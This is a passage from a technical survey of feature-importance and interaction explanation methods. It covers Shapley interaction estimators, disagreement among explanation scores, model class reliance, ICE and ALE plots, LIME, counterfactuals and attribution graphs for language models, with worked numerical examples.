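R·(qᵢ − 1)·(qⱼ − 1)·(product of q over the features in S)

In the tree for fever and cough, only one leaf has a nonzero value, 80. Both shares are 1/2, so R = 20. For a patient with both symptoms, both factors are 2, and the second difference is 20·1·1 = 20, as before.

TreeSHAP-IQ sums the formula over all sets S without listing them. It multiplies polynomials of the form (q + y), one for each remaining feature on the path. Each coefficient of the result is the sum of the products for all sets of one size, which is what the weights of the index require.

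Muschalik and colleagues apply it to a model of California house prices. For one house, both longitude and latitude get credit in the ordinary SHAP values. In the interaction scores, most of latitude's credit goes to the pair, which makes sense because neither coordinate alone identifies a location such as San Francisco. In experiments with eight features, Oh measured 0.01 seconds per prediction for boosted trees and 0.26 seconds for a random forest. A method that works with any model took 0.20 and 1.8 seconds, respectively.

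TreeSHAP-IQ is exact in the same limited sense as Tree SHAP, so when features are correlated, two trees that make the same predictions can get different interaction scores.

### Long inputs and proxy models

Language models need another approach because a text of 1,000 words has 499,500 pairs of words and each model call is slow. Two methods from 2025, SPEX by Kang and colleagues and ProxySPEX by Butler and colleagues, rely on sparsity. If only a few groups of words interact noticeably, finding them should take far fewer model calls than there are subsets of words. ProxySPEX hides random sets of words, records the model's outputs, and trains decision trees to predict the output from which words were visible. It then extracts the interactions from the trees' Fourier coefficients, which measure how strongly the output depends on whether the number of visible words in a group is odd or even.

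Thies, Baniecki and colleagues (2026), in *Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions*, criticise ProxySPEX on two points. Reading the coefficients takes time that grows exponentially with the depth of the trees, so ProxySPEX has to discard some of them. It also returns the interactions of the trees, which may differ from those of the model. Their own method, ProxySHAP, has four steps:

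1. Draw random subsets of the features and record the model's value for each.
2. Train boosted trees to predict the value from the subset.
3. Calculate the interaction scores of these trees exactly, in polynomial time.
4. If it is likely to help, estimate the interactions in the trees' errors from the same samples and add them to the scores.

The last step corrects the bias of the trees but adds noise. For groups of up to k features out of n, the main term in the bound on the correction's variance grows with n^(k−1) and shrinks with the number of model calls. With 100 features, n^(k−1) is 100 for pairs and 10,000 for triples. Thies and colleagues recommend the correction for fewer than 30 features, or when the number of calls is much larger than n^(k−1). In their experiments with medium-sized inputs, that meant more than 10,000 calls.

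The estimators were compared on 54 data sets, including tables, images, text and graphs. The error measure was the sum of squared errors divided by the sum of squared true scores.

| Method | Use of model calls | Reported result |
|---|---|---|
| SHAP-IQ | Each call contributes to every interaction | Fast, but noisy |
| KernelSHAP-IQ | Weighted regression on all interactions | Best earlier method with many calls |
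| ProxySPEX | Fourier coefficients of a tree model | Best earlier method with few calls |
| ProxySHAP | Exact scores of a tree model, with optional correction | Lowest error with few and with many calls |

ProxySHAP's error was often smaller by several orders of magnitude. But the comparison comes from the developers of ProxySHAP, and many of the explained models for tabular data were boosted trees, which a tree-based proxy can imitate easily. Thies and colleagues acknowledge this and report that the advantage also held for transformers, graph networks and other models without trees. On CLIP, a model that matches images with captions, ProxySHAP gave better explanations than ProxySPEX with between 1,000 and 100,000 calls. True interaction scores were not available for CLIP, so they measured how the output changed as they inserted or deleted the highest-ranked parts of the input. The correction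 step did not help on CLIP and made the calculation about ten times slower.

Most of these methods are available in the open-source Python package *shapiq*. The paper introducing it, also titled *shapiq*, describes support for interactions of any order, exact calculation for XGBoost and LightGBM trees through TreeSHAP-IQ, and benchmarks from 11 applications with known true scores. According to the package's introduction, *What Are Shapley Interactions, and Why Should You Care?*, higher orders reveal more but make the explanation harder to interpret.

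### Substitutes or a switch

A negative interaction between two features that raise the output usually suggests redundancy, but it can also mean that the absence of one feature removes the effect of the other. Suppose a patient has a fever but no cough, and the model is the original one, in which only a patient with both symptoms is at risk. The expected risk is 20 with nothing known, 40 with only the fever known, and 0 once the absence of a cough is known. The second difference is 0 − 40 − 0 + 20 = −20, because the missing cough removes the effect of the fever. A patient with both symptoms gets the same score in the model where either is enough, but there the score is negative because the symptoms substitute for each other.

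Oh makes this objection with the same two logical functions and proposes labels that tell the cases apart. For each feature, the method compares the explained instance with background rows and averages three effects:

- the standalone effect, from giving a background row the feature's value;
- the in-context effect, from restoring the feature's value when all other features already have the values of the instance;
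- the effect of the rest, from giving a background row all the values of the instance except this one.

The in-context effect minus the standalone effect is the interaction. A feature is *inactive* if its standalone and in-context effects are both negligible, *standalone* if the two are about equal, *reversed* if they have opposite signs, and *amplified* if the in-context effect is larger. In the remaining cases, the context weakens the feature. The label is then *redundant* if the rest of the features reproduce at least half of the lost effect, and *gated* if they do not. For the fever, this gives:

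| Model and patient | Standalone | In context | Rest | Interaction | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both symptoms required, patient has both | 20 | 40 | 20 | 20 | Amplified |
| Either symptom enough, patient has both | 20 | 0 | 20 | −20 | Redundant |
| Both symptoms required, patient has only a fever | 20 | 0 | −20 | −20 | Gated |

Oh tested the labels on random forests, boosted trees and neural networks trained on functions with known logic. Labels based only on the size and sign of the feature's own Shapley scores never separated redundant from gated cases. The new method identified 74% of redundant cases, 76% of gated cases, and 86% to 88% of all cases. The same rules worked about equally well, at 84% to 91%, when applied to Shapley interaction scores, with the summed scores of the other features as the effect of the rest. A full set of Shapley scores therefore already contains the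 information needed for the labels, and the objection is to reading a pair score in isolation.

The taxonomy can also mislabel features, because it lumps all other features together. Suppose the patient with only a fever is also old, and age adds 50 points of risk independently of the symptoms. The effect of the other features rises from −20 to 30, which is more than half of the lost effect, so the label changes from gated to redundant even though nothing about the fever has changed. Such mistakes may explain why accuracy on redundant cases rose to about 99% when Oh's test specified the interacting feature.

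The labels also depend on what counts as negligible. With a threshold of 10% of the output's standard deviation, the labels on fitted models agreed with those on the true functions in 95% of cases, but with one of 1%, they agreed in only 60% to 70%. Oh's preprint is recent and has a single author, so other researchers probably haven't tested the method yet.

An analyst can avoid both problems for a single suspicious pair by looking at the four values of v in the second difference. These are 60, 80, 80 and 80 when either symptom is enough, and 20, 40, 0 and 0 when the missing cough cancels the fever's effect.

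## Why scores disagree and how often they are right

The table below lists the importance scores from the previous sections for the running example, f = 2·x1 + x2·x3 with independent standard normal features. The model is the true function throughout. The last column gives x1's score as a share of the three features' total.

| Score | What it measures | x1 | x2 | x3 | x1's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
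| Connection weights, squares as first written | Signed sum of weight products | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0% |
| Connection weights, both negative squares reversed | Signed sum of weight products | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 67% |
| Garson, weighted | Share of absolute weights | 0.67 | 0.17 | 0.17 | 67% |
| Garson, unweighted | Share of absolute weights | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 50% |
| Mean slope | Average effect of a small increase | 2 | 0 | 0 | 100% |
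| Root mean square slope | Typical size of that effect | 2 | 1 | 1 | 50% |
| Spread of partial dependence | Variation of the average prediction | 2 | 0 | 0 | 100% |
| Mean absolute SHAP | Share in moving each prediction | 1.60 | 0.32 | 0.32 | 71% |
| Permutation | Rise in error after shuffling | 8 | 2 | 2 | 67% |
| LOCO | Rise in error after retraining without the feature | 4 | 1 | 1 | 67% |
| SAGE | Share of the explained variance | 4 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 80% |
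| Marginal importance | Variance the feature explains alone | 4 | 0 | 0 | 100% |

Many of these differences are only in scale. Halving the permutation scores gives the LOCO scores, and in this example so does squaring the root mean square slopes. Squaring the spread of partial dependence gives marginal importance. On that common scale, x1 always gets 4, and the scores differ only in how they treat the interaction, which has a variance of 1. Marginal importance leaves it out, LOCO counts it in full for both x2 and x3, and SAGE splits it between them. SHAP also splits it, but averages absolute values instead of squares, which makes small effects look larger. The weight-based scores don't fit this scheme because they depend on which weights a network uses to represent the function.

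### Four sources of disagreement

In the table, the model is perfect and every average is exact, so the scores can differ only because they measure different things. Real scores also contain errors. Yasenov and Adams-Cohen split the gap between a feature's population importance and its estimate into two parts:

population importance − estimate = (population importance − fitted importance) + (fitted importance − estimate)

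Fitted importance is what the score would be for the trained model with unlimited test data. The first bracket is model error and the second is estimation error. Model error can come from the accidents of one training run or from a flaw that every run shares, so it helps to separate four sources of disagreement:

- **Different targets.** LOCO and marginal importance disagree about x2 however much data there is.
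- **Different fitted models.** Suppose the data include the proxy Q from the section on permutation, which has a correlation of 0.9 with x2. A model that uses x2 gives it a permutation score of 2, while a model that uses the average of x2 and Q gives it 0.55.
- **Estimation error.** With 100 test rows and a noise variance of 1, one shuffle estimates the score of 2 for x2 with a standard error of about 0.7. The scores of x2 and x3 will then rarely look equal.
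- **A model that has not learned the truth.** A linear regression misses x2·x3 and gives x2 a score near zero, and so will the next one.

Analysts can detect estimation error by recomputing scores with more shuffles and fresh test rows, and they can detect differences between fitted models by retraining. Because fitted models can differ, LENS keeps only interactions that a second model reproduces. Repetition doesn't reveal a flaw that all the runs share. To find one, the analyst needs a model that predicts better or a simulation in which the truth is known. Even simulations can conflict if their targets or functions differ, which is probably why the simulations of connection weights disagreed.

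### The disagreement problem

In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) studied how often local scores conflict and what people do about it. They interviewed 25 data scientists at US technology and finance companies. Of these, 22 almost always used several explanation methods on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. For most of them, a disagreement meant different top features, a different order, or opposite signs. All but one thought the raw numbers from different methods were not comparable.

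Krishna and colleagues turned these answers into six measures. Feature agreement is the share of the top k features that two explanations have in common. Rank agreement counts only the shared features that have the same position in both explanations, sign agreement counts only those with the same sign, and signed rank agreement requires both. The other two measures compare how the explanations order a chosen set of features. One uses rank correlation, and the other uses the share of feature pairs that both explanations put in the same order.

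"The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning" compared six methods: Kernel SHAP, integrated gradients, the plain gradient, the gradient multiplied by the input, SmoothGrad (which averages the gradient over noisy copies of the input) and LIME (which fits a simple linear model to the predictions near one data point). One neural network was trained on seven features of 4,937 criminal defendants, with risk scores from a commercial tool called COMPAS. For this network, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods had negative rank correlations on multiple defendants. For a network that classified news texts, rank agreement among the top 11 words was mostly below 0.1. On images, LIME and Kernel SHAP had a rank correlation of 0.90 when the features were whole segments, while the correlation between integrated gradients and SmoothGrad was 0.001 when the features were single pixels.

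Some of these figures are hard to interpret without a baseline. The COMPAS comparison used the top 5 of 7 features, and any two such sets share at least three, so feature agreement could not fall below 0.6. Random rankings would average 0.71. The news texts averaged about 44 words, so random rankings would have a rank agreement of only about 0.02, and even a value just under 0.1 would be several times better than chance.

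Much of the disagreement probably also arises because the methods measure different things. On the tabular data, the gradient agreed strongly with SmoothGrad, and gradient times input agreed strongly with integrated gradients, but the two groups disagreed strongly with each other. The first group measures slopes, and the second multiplies slopes by the input's difference from a baseline. For the model 2·x1 at x1 = −1, the slope is 2 and the integrated gradient, with a baseline of zero, is −2. The signs conflict for half of all data points, though both numbers are correct. Krishna and colleagues suggest that disagreement may grow with model complexity, since it was at least as strong for neural networks as for logistic regression. That may be true, but this example shows that methods can disagree even on a very simple model.

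In a second study, 25 researchers and practitioners compared pairs of explanations for the COMPAS network. When the explanations disagreed, participants chose Kernel SHAP 67% of the time and gradient times input 7% of the time. A third of their reasons concerned the method's theory or publication date, and another third relied on intuition about the features. Intuition is a poor way to choose, because an explanation that looks wrong may be correctly showing a fault in the model. Fourteen participants had met such disagreements at work. Seven of them relied on personal rules, five had no way to resolve the conflict, and two suggested measuring how faithful each explanation was. The paper's headline figure, that 86% use arbitrary rules or do not know what to do, therefore represents 12 of these 14 people.

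*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes letting developers control how much the scores disagree when they train the model. This could spare users some confusion, but it changes the model, and agreement is weak evidence that the scores are correct. SHAP and integrated gradients give identical scores in the running example, but the impossibility theorem applies to both.

### Model class reliance

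When many models predict about equally well, an analyst can report the range of their reliance on a feature instead of picking one model. Fisher and colleagues start from a class of models, a reference model and a tolerance ε. They define the Rashomon set as the models in the class whose expected loss is at most ε above that of the reference model. A model's reliance on a feature is its error with the feature scrambled divided by its ordinary error. Model class reliance is the range from the lowest to the highest reliance in the Rashomon set.

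The proxy Q shows how wide the range can be. Take all models of the form

2·x1 + [(1 − a)·x2 + a·Q]·x3

with a noise variance of 1 and a correlation of 0.9 between x2 and Q. The expected squared error is 1 + 0.2·a². With ε = 0.05, or 5% of the lowest possible error, every a between −0.5 and 0.5 qualifies.

| Model | Error | Reliance on x2 | Reliance on Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| a = 0.5 | 1.05 | 1.5 | 1.4 |
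| a = 0 (true function) | 1.00 | 3.0 | 1.0 |
| a = −0.5 | 1.05 | 5.1 | 1.4 |

Reliance on x2 ranges from 1.5 to 5.1. At the upper end, the model uses 1.5·x2 − 0.5·Q, so when x2 alone is scrambled, the two large terms no longer offset each other. With ε = 0.2, a model that ignores x2 would qualify. Fisher and colleagues also define a version of reliance based on conditional permutation, which narrows the range for x2 to 1.2–1.5.

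They applied the method to COMPAS, whose formula is secret. Using data on 3,373 defendants from Broward County, Florida, they trained models to predict the COMPAS score for violent reoffending, rather than reoffending itself. The features were age, number of prior offences, whether the charge was a felony, race and sex. They concluded from the range of reliance among well-performing models that race, sex and their proxies were probably not the dominant factors in the score, though COMPAS may still use them. The conclusion also assumes that at least one good model in the class relies on race and sex as much as COMPAS does, which nobody outside the company can verify.

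The range is hard to compute for large models. Fisher and colleagues gave procedures for linear and kernel-based models but left neural networks as an open problem.

### Suppressor variables

Sometimes every good model relies on a feature that is unrelated to the outcome. Suppose one microphone records a voice together with the hum of a fan, and a second records only the hum:

x1 = signal + noise, x2 = noise, Y = signal

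If the signal and the noise are independent, x2 alone carries no information about Y. Yet the best predictor is x1 − x2, which recovers the signal exactly. Statisticians call x2 a suppressor variable, and Haufe and colleagues drew attention to the problem in 2014. With a variance of 1 for both the signal and the noise, the scores are:

| Score | x1 | x2 |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient | 1 | −1 |
| Permutation | 4 | 2 |
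| Conditional importance (LOCO) | 1 | 0.5 |
| Shapley importance (conditional SAGE) | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| Marginal importance | 0.5 | 0 |

A formula that Fisher and colleagues prove for linear models shows where the permutation score comes from. With coefficients β₁ and β₂, scrambling x2 raises the squared error by

2·β₂·[Cov(Y, x2) − β₁·Cov(x1, x2)] = 2·(−1)·[0 − 1·1] = 2

The covariance of x2 with the outcome is zero, so its whole score comes from the covariance between the two features. The conditional importance of x2 increases with the variance of the noise. If that variance is 9, x1 alone explains 10% of the variance of Y, so the conditional importance of x2 rises to 0.9.

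These scores are right for someone deciding whether to keep the second microphone. They mislead someone who wants to know where the voice is, and the negative coefficient doesn't mean that the voice gets quieter as the hum gets louder. Reporting marginal importance next to a conditional score reveals the problem, but x2 in the running example shows the same pattern, with marginal importance 0 and conditional importance 1. An interaction score distinguishes the two cases, because the microphone predictor x1 − x2 is additive and so has zero interaction, while x2·x3 in the running example is pure interaction.

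### How often scores recover the truth

Yasenov and Adams-Cohen measured how well scores recover the population importance they are meant to estimate. They checked single-feature models against marginal importance, LOCO against conditional importance, and conditional SAGE against Shapley importance. Their 48 scenarios covered every combination of two sample sizes (200 and 1,000 rows), two feature counts (10 and 50), three correlations (0, 0.5 and 0.9) and four kinds of function. They simulated each scenario 50 times. In every scenario, 60% of the features were irrelevant. The rest included pairs that entered the function only through their average, and proxies that did not enter it at all.

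Two of the six learners, TabPFN-3 and TabICLv2, are tabular foundation models, which are pretrained networks that read the labelled rows as context and predict new rows without further training. The other four are three kinds of boosted trees (XGBoost, LightGBM and CatBoost) and the elastic net, a penalised linear regression. The table gives the share of the k top-ranked features that are truly important, where k is the number of truly important features.

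| Target and function | TabPFN-3 | TabICLv2 | Boosted trees | Elastic net |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal, linear | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.88–0.93 | 1.00 |
| Marginal, nonlinear | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.77–0.85 | 0.55 |
| Conditional, linear | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.94–0.95 | 1.00 |
| Conditional, nonlinear | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.90–0.91 | 0.52 |
| Conditional, interactions only | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.79–0.83 | 0.37 |
| Shapley, linear | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.97–0.98 | 0.97 |
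| Shapley, nonlinear | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.90–0.91 | 0.49 |
| Shapley, interactions only | 0.96 | 0.95 | 0.89–0.95 | 0.36 |

The foundation models clearly lead only for marginal importance. For conditional importance, they also ranked features better on average, but they identified the important ones about as often as the boosted trees did. SAGE was too slow to run on the scenarios with 50 features, so the Shapley rows cover only those with 10 and aren't evidence that SAGE handles interactions better than LOCO.

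On functions made only of products, LOCO missed almost a fifth of the important features even with the best learners. The rank correlation between true and estimated conditional importance, computed over the relevant features only, fell from 0.92 on linear functions to 0.73 on products for TabPFN-3, and from about 0.89 to between 0.65 and 0.71 for boosted trees. Excess prediction error, as a share of the outcome's variance, rose from about 0.02 to 0.22 for TabPFN-3, and from about 0.11 to between 0.40 and 0.55 for boosted trees. The elastic net had learned nothing, since its excess error was 0.81 and the signal made up 80% of the variance. Its 0.37 and 0.36 in the table are about what random selection would achieve.

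Good predictions did not guarantee good scores, though. On interactions data with 1,000 rows, 50 features and a correlation of 0.9, LOCO found 67% of the important features with TabPFN-3 and 57% with TabICLv2, compared with an average of 75% with boosted trees.

Marginal importance is zero for every feature in these functions, so any nonzero score is an error. The absolute scores, summed over all features, were 0.07 times the outcome's variance for TabPFN-3, 0.32 times for TabICLv2 and between 1.7 and 6.5 times for boosted trees. Yasenov and Adams-Cohen note that their protocol may explain part of the boosted trees' error, because they tuned the trees once on all features and reused the settings for single-feature models, which can then overfit badly.

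They name other limits. All features were continuous and normally distributed, with no missing values, and SAGE used the true feature distribution, which analysts would have to estimate. They also limited tuning to save computing time and did not separate model error from estimation error. The number of important features was known in advance, so accuracy will probably be lower than in the table when an analyst has to choose a cutoff.

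### Averaging models instead of scores

Scores that vary between training runs can be averaged, as de Oña and Garrido did with their 50 networks. Paillard, Reyero Lobo and colleagues (2026), in *Aggregate Models, Not Explanations*, show that for LOCO and SAGE, averaging the models' predictions and scoring the combined model once works better than averaging their scores.

The reason is that the error of a LOCO score depends on the excess errors of two models. Suppose the full model in the running example has an excess error of 0.6 and the model without x2 has one of 0.4, all from random variation between training runs. LOCO then estimates the importance of x2 as 1 + 0.4 − 0.6 = 0.8. Averaging ten such scores still gives 0.8. Averaging the predictions of B models, whose outputs have correlation ρ, multiplies this kind of excess error by

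ρ + (1 − ρ)/B

With ten models and a correlation of 0.5, the factor is 0.55. The excess errors fall to 0.33 and 0.22, and the estimate improves to 0.89. The gain is larger when the models are more varied. Errors that all models share remain, so ten linear regressions would still miss x2·x3.

In simulations with 20 features, the combined model gave more accurate LOCO and SAGE scores for both random forests and neural networks, and separated relevant from irrelevant features better. The choice makes much less difference for permutation scores, because they use the same model before and after shuffling, so most of the excess error cancels. It makes no difference for scores that are linear in the model, such as the mean slope.

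Paillard and colleagues also predicted body mass index from blood proteins in 46,382 participants of the UK Biobank. Ten boosted-tree models had an average R² of 0.54, and their combined predictions reached 0.62. The combined model gave clearer LOCO scores to two proteins that earlier research had linked to insulin and fat mass, while the error bars on the averaged scores largely overlapped zero. The true importances are unknown here, so this is supporting evidence at best. The advice also applies only to questions about the population, so an auditor of one deployed model has to score that model itself.

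### What a confidence interval must include

Williamson and colleagues give confidence intervals for population importance that account for the limited number of test rows, but they treat model error as negligible. Their theory requires the typical distance between the model and the best predictor to shrink faster than n^(−1/4) as the number of rows n grows. At exactly that rate, halving the distance takes 16 times as much data. Paillard and colleagues argue that flexible models usually converge much more slowly. They cite rates worse than n^(−1/(d+2)) for neural networks with d features. Even at that rate, halving the distance with 20 features would take about four million times as much data. Simple structure in the data may help, but they doubt that it helps enough. An interval based on the test rows alone can therefore be narrow and still miss the true importance.

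An accurate interval must also account for the choice of training rows, the random starting point of training, and any shuffling or sampling in the score itself. The direct way to do this is to repeat the whole procedure, including training, on resampled data. But this doesn't account for a flaw that every retrained model shares. Fisher and colleagues tested such intervals with linear models on data whose true relation was increasingly curved. Ordinary bootstrap intervals began to miss the true reliance too often at moderate curvature. Intervals for model class reliance, which were two to four times as wide, still captured it often enough at that level but failed when the curvature was stronger. Larger samples generally made the problem worse, because the intervals tightened around the wrong value.

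## How importance scores compare with other post hoc explanations

Even an exact importance score gives little information about how a model uses a feature. If x is standard normal, then x, (x² − 1)/√2 and the sign of x all have a variance of 1. If any one of these were the only term for x in an additive model with independent features, x would get a LOCO score of 1, although the first is a straight line, the second is U-shaped and the third jumps at zero. The score leaves out the shape and direction of the effect, the region where it occurs and the cases it affects. Other post hoc explanations provide some of this information, usually less compactly.

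### One curve for each row

An individual conditional expectation (ICE) plot draws one curve for each row of a data set, showing how the model's prediction for that row changes as one feature moves through its range and the row's other values stay fixed. *Peeking Inside the Black Box* (Goldstein, Kapelner and colleagues, 2013) introduced the plot to show differences between rows that partial dependence averages away. The partial dependence curve is the mean of the ICE curves, so ICE needs no more model calls than partial dependence.

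In the running example, f = 2·x1 + x2·x3, each row's ICE curve for x2 is a straight line whose slope is that row's value of x3. About half of the lines rise and half fall, so their average is flat, but the individual lines make the effect of x2 obvious. The lines for x1 are parallel, with slope 2, because x1 does not interact with other features. The plot for x2 does not show which feature x2 interacts with, but colouring each line by its row's value of x3 does. Colouring works less well when more than two features interact. In x1·x2·x3, the slope for x2 is x1·x3, and colouring by x3 alone shows no trend.

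Goldstein and colleagues give an example from a clinical trial of 156 depressed patients treated with either cognitive therapy or the drug paroxetine. The average curve for treatment was flat, but the individual curves crossed, and switching treatment changed the predicted depression score by between −3 and +3 points, a clinically significant range. The model generally predicted better results with cognitive therapy for married patients and with paroxetine for unmarried ones.

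Crossing curves may also reflect noise or overfitting (*Explainable Machine Learning in Healthcare*, 2026). To check, Goldstein and colleagues retrain the model on 19 artificial data sets without interactions, much as Friedman and Popescu do for the H-statistic, and hide the real plot among the 19 new ones. A viewer who picks out the real plot has evidence of an interaction at the 5% level. Goldstein and colleagues found the treatment plot easy to identify, but a plot for the acidity of white wine was much harder. They had already seen the real plots, though, so a fair test would need other viewers.

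ICE curves also include predictions for impossible combinations of feature values when features are correlated. Marking each row's actual value on its curve helps the reader see which stretches lie far from the data. With thousands of rows, the curves cover one another, as *VINE* (2019) points out, so analysts often plot only a sample.

### Accumulated local effects

Accumulated local effects (ALE) take the same input as partial dependence and also return one average curve, but they move each row only a short distance. Apley (2016), in *Visualizing the Effects of Predictor Variables in Black Box Supervised Learning Models*, gives the following method:

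1. Divide the feature's range into K intervals with about the same number of rows in each.
2. For each row, calculate the prediction with the feature at the upper end of the row's interval, minus the prediction with it at the lower end.
3. Average these differences within each interval.
4. Add up the averages from left to right, and shift the curve so that its mean is zero.

In the earlier snow model, the method might evaluate a day of heavy snowfall at −3 °C and −1 °C, but not at 10 °C. Taking differences within a row also removes the effects of features correlated with the one of interest.

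Apley compared ALE and partial dependence curves on 200 rows in which x1 and x2 were nearly equal and the outcome was x1 + x2². For a regression tree, the ALE curves were close to the true line and parabola, while partial dependence was far off at low values because it relied on predictions for combinations of x1 and x2 that were absent from the data. When he trained neural networks on 50 new data sets with some noise, the ALE curves were close to the truth every time, but many of the partial dependence curves were useless.

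ALE does not solve the problem of x2 in the running example. Its curve for x2 is flat because the average slope near any value of x2 is the average of x3, which is zero. The ALE surface for the pair recovers x2·x3. If x2 and x3 have a correlation of ρ, the ALE curve for x2 becomes ρ·(x2² − 1)/2, because rows with a high x2 tend to have a high x3 and so a positive slope. (Apley's paper leaves out the division by 2, but it follows from his definition.) The partial dependence curve stays flat. Apley considers it unclear which curve is more meaningful. The U-shaped ALE curve is easy to misread, since the prediction for each row still changes linearly with x2.

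With n rows, computing accumulated local effects takes 2n predictions for one feature and 4n for a pair, however many intervals there are. Partial dependence takes K·n and K²·n on a grid with K values per feature. With 1,000 rows and K = 50, a pair takes 4,000 predictions with accumulated local effects and 2.5 million with partial dependence. *Measuring Variable Importance via Accumulated Local Effects* turns the same local effects into an importance score.

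### Local surrogates

A surrogate is a simple model that imitates a complicated one. LIME, which Ribeiro and colleagues introduced in 2016, fits a linear surrogate to a model's predictions around one data point. It generates altered copies of the point, runs the original model on them, and gives closer copies more weight in the fit.

The result depends on what counts as close. Suppose the copies come from the data distribution, and their weights follow a bell curve around the point (1, 2, 3) with standard deviation s. By hand calculation, the coefficients for the running example are 2, 3/(1 + s²) and 2/(1 + s²):

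| Neighbourhood | x1 | x2 | x3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very small s | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| s = 1 | 2 | 1.5 | 1 |
| Very large s | 2 | 0 | 0 |

The first row contains the slopes of f at the point, and the last contains the coefficients of an ordinary regression on the whole data set. A user who sees only the middle row cannot tell how much of it describes the chosen point.

For text and images, LIME usually hides words or image segments and fits a model that predicts the output from which ones remain visible. Asashiba and colleagues note that this model has the same additive form as SHAP but lacks local accuracy, so its parts need not add up to the prediction. If hiding a feature in the running example sets it to zero and all subsets have equal weight, the fit at (1, 2, 3) has coefficients of 2, 3 and 3 and a constant of −1.5. The coefficients and constant sum to 6.5, while the prediction is 8. Kernel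 SHAP returns the same three scores but requires the total to equal the prediction.

### Global surrogates

A global surrogate is a single simple model that approximates the original model's predictions on the whole data set. The share of variance it misses indicates how far to trust it, but only on average. In the running example, the linear surrogate 2·x1 captures 80% of the variance, but at (1, 2, 3) it predicts 2 instead of 8.

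Additive models with a few pair terms are a good compromise because a reader can plot every term. Here, adding x2·x3 makes the surrogate exact. With many features, the analyst has to select which pairs to include, as in the tests of Neural Interaction Detection and LENS. Selecting these pairs is perhaps the best practical use of interaction scores.

If the surrogate predicts real outcomes as well as the original model does, it may be better to deploy the surrogate. The Explainable Boosting Machine, which Asashiba and colleagues mention, avoids the need for a separate surrogate by fitting main effects and pair terms directly to the outcomes, so these terms are both the model and its explanation.

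### Counterfactual explanations

A counterfactual explanation takes one data point and a desired output, and returns a nearby point at which the model gives that output. For a rejected loan applicant, it might be that the model would have approved the loan if the applicant's income had been €3,000 higher. The running example predicts 8 at (1, 2, 3). Four ways to lower the prediction to 5 are:

| What changes | New point | Distance |
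|---|---|---|
| x1 only | (−0.5, 2, 3) | 1.5 |
| x2 only | (1, 1, 3) | 1.0 |
| x3 only | (1, 2, 1.5) | 1.5 |
| All three | about (0.58, 1.43, 2.70) | 0.77 |

The first three can be read off ICE curves, where each curve crosses 5. SHAP gives both x2 and x3 a score of 3, but x2 needs a smaller change because the slope at this point is 3 for x2 and 2 for x3. Counterfactuals therefore show which feature to change, which Shapley values cannot do.

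A prediction usually has many counterfactuals, and the choice among them depends on how one measures distance. Changing all three features is the shortest route, but a person may find it easier to change only one. An unrestricted search may also return a counterfactual in which the person is younger, or one with a combination of values that never occurs. Even a realistic counterfactual describes only the model's behavior, since a change that raises someone's income may also affect their debts or address.

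### Access, cost and suitability

The table compares all the families of methods covered so far. There are n rows, p features and K grid values.

| Family | Access needed | Cost | Correlated features | Sign | Images and text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Connection weights, Garson | Weights | No model calls | Formulas ignore the data | Only connection weights | Poor |
| Impurity importance | Training record of the trees | No model calls | Can favour irrelevant features | No | Poor |
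| Slopes, integrated gradients | Gradients | 1 gradient per row; usually 20–300 for integrated gradients | Slopes use real rows; paths may leave the data | Yes | Good |
| Permutation | Predictions and outcomes | n calls per feature and shuffle | Impossible rows, unless conditional | No | Poor |
| LOCO | Retraining and outcomes | 1 new model per feature | Low scores for features with proxies | No | Poor |
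| Partial dependence, ICE | Predictions | K·n calls per feature | Impossible rows | Yes | Poor |
| H-statistic | Predictions | Up to 3n² calls per pair | Impossible rows; can exceed 1 | No | Poor |
| ALE | Predictions | 2n calls per feature, 4n per pair | Mostly avoids impossible rows | Yes, on average | Poor |
| SHAP and Shapley interactions | Predictions | Up to 2^p subsets per prediction; fast for trees | Impossible rows or credit for unused features | Yes | Good with words or segments |
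| SAGE | Predictions and outcomes | Many sampled subsets | Same choice as SHAP | No | Limited |
| LIME | Predictions | 1 call per altered copy | Impossible rows if features vary separately | Yes | Good with words or segments |
| Global surrogate | Predictions | n calls, then fitting | Real rows, but terms may not be unique | Yes | Poor |
| Counterfactual | Predictions; gradients help | Depends on the search | May suggest impossible rows | Direction of change | Possible with realistic edits |

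The methods marked "poor" in the last column mostly need a feature to mean the same thing in every row, which is true of age but not of the pixel in the top left corner of an image.

### Internal features of language models

Large language models read text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A global score for "the fifth token" would be meaningless, and words have no scale along which to vary them for an ICE or ALE curve. Researchers can compute local scores for words and their interactions, but these scores do not show the steps between the text and the answer. Many researchers therefore score internal features, which are patterns of activity inside the model that often correspond to a concept.

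Single neurons are hard to use as units of explanation because one neuron often responds to several unrelated concepts. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic (2025) train a substitute for the layers that contain a language model's neurons. The substitute has up to 30 million features, of which at most a few hundred are active at any token. In an 18-layer test model, the version with the substitute predicted the same next token as the original in half of the test cases.

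An attribution graph shows how a model's internal features contribute to its output for one prompt. It is built from a substitute for the model, with correction terms added for the substitute's errors and the attention patterns held fixed. (Attention moves information between tokens.) The substitute's output then matches the original model's exactly, and the input to each internal feature is a sum of contributions from earlier features, which the graph draws as arrows. When the model completes "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG", the graph shows three main paths, one from each of the words Digital, Analytics and Group, through internal features for their first letters.

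The correction terms guarantee the exact match, so the match does not prove that the model works this way. Ameisen and colleagues therefore switched off internal features in the original model and compared the effects on later features with the graph's influence scores. The rank correlation was 0.72. Predictions were much worse for effects many layers away.

The graphs also fail when the important step is in the attention patterns. If a text mentions Aunt Sally and later breaks off after "Aunt", the graph attributes the predicted "Sally" to the earlier "Sally" but not to the matching word "Aunt". Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) extended the method to explain attention patterns through pairs of internal features. Each pair has an exact coefficient, much as in a bilinear layer, because the model calculates attention scores by multiplying two weighted sums.

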